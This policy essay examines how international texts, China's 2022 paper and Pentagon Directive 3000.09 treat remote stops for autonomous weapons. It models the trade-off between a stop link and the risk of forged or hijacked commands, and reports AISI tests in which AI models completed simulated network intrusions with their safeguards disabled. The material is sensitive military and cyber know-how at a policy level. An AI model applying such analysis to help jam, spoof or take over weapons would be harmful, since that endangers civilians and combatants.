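The December draft doesn't mention hacking, spoofing or unauthorised control, so the concern of 2019 is no longer in the text. The closest clause calls for states to ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters "without human intervention". The drafters had in mind software that keeps learning in the field. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants disliked the word "significantly", which leaves room for smaller changes. A larger gap is that an intruder who retargets the munition is also a human intervening, so a weapon that anyone could take over would satisfy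 the clause.

A different paragraph might prohibit using such a weapon indirectly, because it bans the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. An owner who knew that its munitions accepted forged commands would struggle to claim that it could limit their effects. But this is an inference from a general rule, and a government that had not looked for the flaw could say it was unaware of any.

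### The text agreed in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Express Tribune, put the number of countries at 128 and noted that the text was not yet public. The stop clause was still in the draft that week. Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), urged states to keep "the ability to deactivate or neutralize" the weapon.

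Russian and American diplomats made extensive cuts on the last day. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the cuts, which include ethical considerations and the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting, says a requirement for people to review targets chosen by AI was also cut. Neither source lists deactivation among the cuts, so the stop clause probably survived, but they don't show whether it still contains "and/or".

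Two of the known changes between the December draft and the final report would weaken any stop clause. First, the draft required states to take its measures into account when they design and develop weapons, but the final report dropped its references to design and development. An army can't add a receiver, a secret key or a separate stop channel to a munition after launch, so a rule that covers only use applies too late to add most of the protections against outsiders. Second, the final report dropped the word "reliable", so it gives no reason to prefer a stop that nearly always works to one that often fails.

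The report does not cover a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Norway explained this with examples recorded in a United Nations transcript. A particular enemy vehicle, known by its licence plate, is a specific target, and a convoy of tanks moving down a particular road is a specific group. Three enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield are not a specific group, even if the operator has identified each of them.

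The report would therefore not cover most weapons with last-mile autonomy. The pilot has already chosen the target when the software takes over, so the stop clause would not apply to the drone, even if jamming then kept the pilot from calling off the attack. The ordinary duty to cancel an unlawful attack would still apply.

The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia are harder to classify. If Ukrainian investigators are right, the crews chose a petrol station and the software chose what to hit there, most likely propane tanks. The group's chairman said that a weapon counts as autonomous when it picks individual objects from a class of targets, according to another United Nations transcript. Russia could reply that its crews had chosen one specific target, the petrol station.

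States also disagree about how far the report's measures bind them. The ICRC called the measures a minimum for every autonomous weapon, while Canada did not regard them as existing obligations or as obligations that must all be met together. If Canada is right, an army could limit a weapon's area and duration without including a way to stop it.

### Two more years of talks

The experts sent their report to the convention's November 2026 Review Conference. Seven countries, among them Brazil, Austria and Ireland, wanted the conference to open negotiations on binding rules, and 76 states had backed negotiations by the end of the September meeting. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

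Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. Løvold works for an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, but the outcome is not in dispute. Anews reports that the expert group can develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was still possible.

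A new international duty on remote stops is unlikely before 2028, and even then one state could block it. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide on its own forms of human control. Under that approach, each state could choose a remote stop, a timer or some other method.

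### China's test

China's definition of the autonomous weapons to ban includes the inability to be stopped. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, China listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its mission, cannot be terminated once started, kills indiscriminately, and can learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

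A weapon appears to fit the description only if it has all five characteristics. A manufacturer could therefore avoid the description by adding a stop mechanism, even one whose signal an enemy could easily jam or forge. The paper doesn't specify how reliable the mechanism must be, or whether a timer counts as a way to terminate the weapon.

China also describes acceptable weapons, which can be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time and use them securely and reliably. Many weapons are neither acceptable nor unacceptable under these definitions. A drone like those in Zaporizhzhia has no receiver, so nobody can suspend it, and it would not count as acceptable. It would not count as unacceptable either, because it looks for a fixed list of objects and there is no sign that it learns in flight. Avoiding a ban under China's test is therefore much easier than qualifying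 as "acceptable".

### What the Pentagon requires

The most detailed public rules are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Biden administration reissued in January 2023. The directive is internal policy that binds the US armed forces.

Designers must give trained operators clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. A weapon that ends its own attack at those limits can meet this requirement without a communications link.

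The directive does not require every autonomous weapon to have a remote stop after launch. It defines a separate class of supervised autonomous weapons, whose operators can end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Most other autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field, so those officials decide when a weapon can operate without a person able to stop it.

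The directive defines failure to include cyber-attacks, jamming, spoofing, decoys and tampering in the supply chain. It also requires safety features, protection against tampering, and cybersecurity, in proportion to the possible consequences of a mistaken attack or of interference by unauthorised people. This gives designers a reason to protect a self-destruct order more strongly than an abort order, although the directive doesn't state this explicitly.

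U.S. Defense Department Directive 3000.09 has a specific rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed vehicle and its link weakens or fails, it may not select new targets by itself, but it may still finish an attack on a target the operator selected earlier. The rule therefore prevents a jammer from turning a supervised drone into one that chooses its own targets, but it permits the drone to continue an attack when someone blocks an order to abort.

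In June 2026 President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, which also restricts vendors' ability to disable military AI, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September. 凤凰网 reports that the government had not published a new version by late September, so any changes to the rules on deactivation, interference or lost links were unknown. It also notes that parts of the 2023 directive resemble the provisions that American diplomats helped to remove in Geneva. The resemblance is a reason to watch for similar cuts, but it is not evidence that the Pentagon has made them.

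### A pledge on deactivation

The United States also led the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that more than fifty states have endorsed, though China and Russia have not.

The first version of the declaration, from February 2023, called on states to build military AI so that they could disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaved in unintended ways. The final version, from November 2023, calls for appropriate safeguards against failure and mentions disengaging or deactivating the system only as an example. A state that considers its other safeguards appropriate can therefore endorse the declaration and still field a weapon it can't stop remotely.

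The declaration's commitment also concerns unintended behaviour, but a munition that strikes a depot after a ceasefire because its crew had ordered the attack is following its instructions, and so is one that obeys a well-forged order. The declaration calls for rigorous security testing across a system's life, but it doesn't connect that testing to the deactivation function.

### Where designers have to choose

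| Text | Force | A way to stop the weapon | Protection from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Binds its parties | A duty to cancel or suspend some attacks, by no particular means | No specific rule |
| 2019 guiding principles | Not binding | None | Consider hacking and spoofing |
| December 2025 draft | Not binding | Deactivation, a built-in mechanism, or both | None |
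| China's 2022 paper | Not binding | Suspension at any time, for "acceptable" weapons | Secure use, without details |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds US forces | Deactivation procedures, and limits on time and area | Cybersecurity and protection against tampering |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Deactivation as one possible safeguard | Security testing |

Directive 3000.09 comes closest to requiring both a way to stop a weapon and protection against misuse of that control, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should do when the two conflict. Once the operator has selected the target, a munition that aborts when it loses its communications link and one that continues could both comply.

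The international texts specify even less. For example, none requires a weapon to check who sent a stop order, so a munition that obeyed anyone's abort signal could satisfy the stop clause in the December draft.

Written security requirements also don't guarantee that a weapon is secure. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 called for protection against tampering and for secure information systems, but Pentagon testers still broke into weapons under development during the next five years. Most of those weapons were probably not autonomous, so the tests don't measure how well the directive itself worked.

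## When is a remote stop worth the risk it brings?

The legal texts leave each army to decide whether a remote stop is worth the risk that outsiders will exploit it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre approaches the problem through a weapon's "damage potential", which is how much harm it can do between the moment it starts to go wrong and the moment a person corrects it. This depends on the warhead, the kind of target, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. A remote stop can reduce the damage potential by letting a person intervene sooner.

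Scharre gives an example from the Kosovo war. On 17 April 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the video became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steering the weapon sent it into an empty field.

Operators often notice a fault only after the first wrong attack, so Scharre thinks they are more useful for limiting the damage than for preventing it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. The Patriot had misclassified the Tornado as a missile, and its operator approved the shot. But the crews quickly regained control after each error. Scharre thinks a Patriot that nobody could switch off might well have repeated the Tornado error, because the same conditions would probably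 have recurred.

Scharre also warns about flaws that a whole fleet shares. Thousands of copies of one program will make the same mistake in the same way, which thousands of soldiers are unlikely to do. Even a low error rate can then do a lot of damage. If a weapon attacks friendly forces in one of every 10,000 encounters with them, two million encounters would result in 200 such attacks.

Scharre discusses cutting the link to keep hackers out, but only in a footnote. He calls it "a strange choice" because an intruder could still tamper with the weapon during maintenance and would then be harder to stop. He concludes that it is probably less risky to keep a person able to intervene where possible, but he gives no figures. He also expected capable armed forces to have links that resist jamming, but many of the drones in Ukraine lack them.

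### A rough calculation

A simple comparison shows what the decision depends on. The figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the army uses a link only to send stop orders, but the receiver is connected to the guidance computer, so an intruder might also be able to steer the munition. The link is worth having if:

p × s × D > f × M + t × H

| Symbol | Meaning, for one flight | Example |
|---|---|---|
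| p | Chance that the owner needs to stop the munition | 0.001 |
| s | Chance that the stop arrives in time and works | 0.8 |
| D | Harm that a successful stop averts | 100 |
| f | Chance that an outsider forges a stop | 0.01 |
| M | Cost of a lost mission | 1 |
| t | Chance of a takeover | 0.0001 |
| H | Harm from a takeover | 500 |

D is measured in lost missions, so D = 100 means the army would give up 100 missions to avoid one wrong strike. D should include only harm that a timer or another limit set before launch would not have prevented.

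Benefit: 0.001 × 0.8 × 100 = 0.08

Cost: 0.01 × 1 + 0.0001 × 500 = 0.06

The army should keep the link, but its benefit only slightly outweighs the risk it brings. If jamming cuts s, the share of stop orders that work, to 0.3, the benefit falls to 0.03, which is less than the risk. The benefit equals the risk when s is 0.6, so at least six in ten stop orders have to work to justify the link.

Takeovers account for 0.05 of the 0.06 in expected harm, even though they are a hundred times less likely than forged stops in this example. If the army uses a separate channel that can only stop the munition, takeovers through the link become impossible (t = 0) and the expected harm falls to 0.01. The link is then worth having even under jamming.

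### What the averages hide

In the formula, the chance that a stop order arrives does not depend on how badly it is needed, but an attacker can choose to block the order exactly when the owner needs it most. Suppose that nine in ten times a stop is needed, the cause is an ordinary mistake that would do 50 units of harm, and the stop works 90 per cent of the time. The tenth time, the weapon is about to strike during a ceasefire that a hostile faction wants to wreck. The strike would do 550 units of harm, and the faction jams every stop order.

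The average harm is still 100, and stops still work about 80 per cent of the time. But the benefit is now only 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 50, or about 0.04, so an ordinary link is no longer worth the risk it brings. An army that measures s on a training range would miss this, because nobody there is trying to block the order.

A forger can also choose when to send a forged stop, and would probably save it for an important mission. If that mission is worth five ordinary ones, the loss from forged stops rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

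A shared key can turn many small risks into one large one. If the army flies 1,000 munitions, each with its own key, it might lose about ten missions to forged stops, at different times. If they all share one key, it might instead face a 1 per cent chance of losing all 1,000 missions together. The average loss is the same, but losing every mission at once could lose the army a battle. If that defeat does as much harm as losing 20,000 ordinary missions, the expected harm from forged stops is equivalent to 0.2 missions per munition, well above the benefit of 0.08.

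Scharre's warning about shared flaws therefore applies to the link as well as the targeting software. But a shared flaw in the targeting software makes a stop more valuable. If all 1,000 munitions start attacking the wrong vehicles, a stop order that reaches them could prevent far more harm than the formula counts for a single flight.

The army may also need the link for other purposes, such as choosing targets or watching video. In that case the risk of takeover exists with or without a stop command, and the army should count only forged stops as a drawback of the command. In the original example, that means a loss of 0.01 against a benefit of 0.08.

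Nobody outside the armed forces knows the true values, and the armed forces may not know them well either. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found after the Challenger accident that NASA's estimates of the risk of losing a space shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. A much smaller error could reverse the result here. If the army needs a stop on one flight in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the benefit falls to 0.008, and even a stop-only channel brings more risk than benefit.

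D also depends on how much the owner cares about the people the weapon might kill. An owner willing to hit civilians could set D close to zero, although the law of armed conflict forbids that.

### Three weapons compared

The case for a link used only for stopping is weakest for short-range attack drones, because little can change during their flight. Scharre makes a similar point by comparing the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and the Harpy for more than two and a half hours. If reasons to stop a weapon arise at a steady rate, a Harpy's owner is over 30 times as likely to need to stop it in flight. A small drone that reaches its target within ten minutes is much closer to HARM than to the Harpy.

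But a cheap drone also costs little to lose. Suppose the army adds a $20 stop-only receiver to a $1,000 drone that has no link:

- If outsiders forge a stop on one flight in 100, the lost drones cost $10 a flight on average. With the receiver, the total is $30.
- If the army needs a stop on one flight in 10,000 and jamming lets 30 per cent of the orders through, the receiver prevents one wrong strike in about 33,000 flights.
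- Each prevented strike therefore costs about $1 million.

The risk that outsiders exploit a remote stop is too high to accept for the sake of an empty truck, but many people would accept it to save a family. A receiver for stop commands therefore makes more sense on drones flying towards a town than on those attacking trenches. Most short-range drones already have a link for steering, so letting the pilot abort an attack over that link adds little risk.

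The case for a dedicated stop is strongest for the long-patrol munition. It patrols for hours, during which a ceasefire might begin or civilians might arrive, and it carries only one warhead, which limits what an outsider can do with it. A stop-only receiver looks worth the risk unless jamming is so heavy that stop orders hardly ever arrive. M is also low if the order only aborts the attack.

A remote stop has both greater benefits and greater risks on a large armed aircraft. Scharre imagines a fully autonomous one that carries several missiles and hunts radars for 8 to 24 hours. If its targeting failed, it could keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. It could also patrol before a war had begun, so one wrong attack might start the war. An outsider who took it over would have the same missiles and range, and a forged self-destruct order could cost the owner tens of millions of dollars.

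The owner can reduce these drawbacks because the aircraft can land, so an ordinary stop need not destroy it. An air force also has few enough of these aircraft to give each its own key. The air force should be very reluctant to fly an aircraft it cannot stop, and the risk of takeover is a reason to protect the link heavily or to limit what the link can do.

### AI systems that can hack

The chances of a forged stop and a takeover also depend on how many people can break into a well-protected computer system and how much it costs them. Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) since April 2026 suggest that AI is making this easier. That month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI estimated the task would take human experts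 about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version had succeeded in six of ten attempts and had completed a second simulation in three of ten. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes the second simulation as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which makes it the closest of these tests to an attack on a physical machine. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

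AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while an older model had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

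The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, and no human defenders were watching the network. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than the researchers intended, although without login details. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the older model, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI nevertheless called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity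 test* (2026).

These tests did not involve a weapon or a radio link, so they do not directly measure f or t. Like a human attacker, a model would more likely get in through the computers that store keys, load software and run the operators' consoles than by forging a signature. Keeping those computers off the internet would deny most outsiders the network access that the models had from the start, though it would not stop an insider or an infected USB drive.

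The low price matters most for insurgents and criminals, since large states can already employ skilled hackers. For now, the most capable models come with safeguards, but AISI expects that models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, may have comparable ability in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that these attacks exploited existing kinds of weakness, but faster, more persistently and more cheaply, which suggests that systems with those weaknesses are the most exposed. Owners can use the same models to find flaws first, but repairing thousands of stored munitions takes longer than updating a website.

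AI might also help break the cryptography. According to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, in December 2026 the US National Security Agency called discoveries by AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. If someone broke the method a whole fleet uses to check its orders, f and t could rise sharply for every munition at once.

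In the worked example, even a small rise in t, from 0.0001 to 0.00014, means an ordinary link is no longer worth the risk. A stop-only channel remains worth the risk until f rises eightfold, from 0.01 to 0.08. Better hacking therefore strengthens the case for sending stop commands over a separate channel from steering commands.

It also makes tampering before launch easier, which raises p, so it does not necessarily strengthen the case for removing the stop. If p, f and t all double, the ordinary link's benefit rises to 0.16 and its risk to 0.12, so the link is still worth having. But this assumes the stop works on a weapon someone has tampered with. Scharre warns that a single hack could both cause wrong attacks and prevent operators from retaking control.
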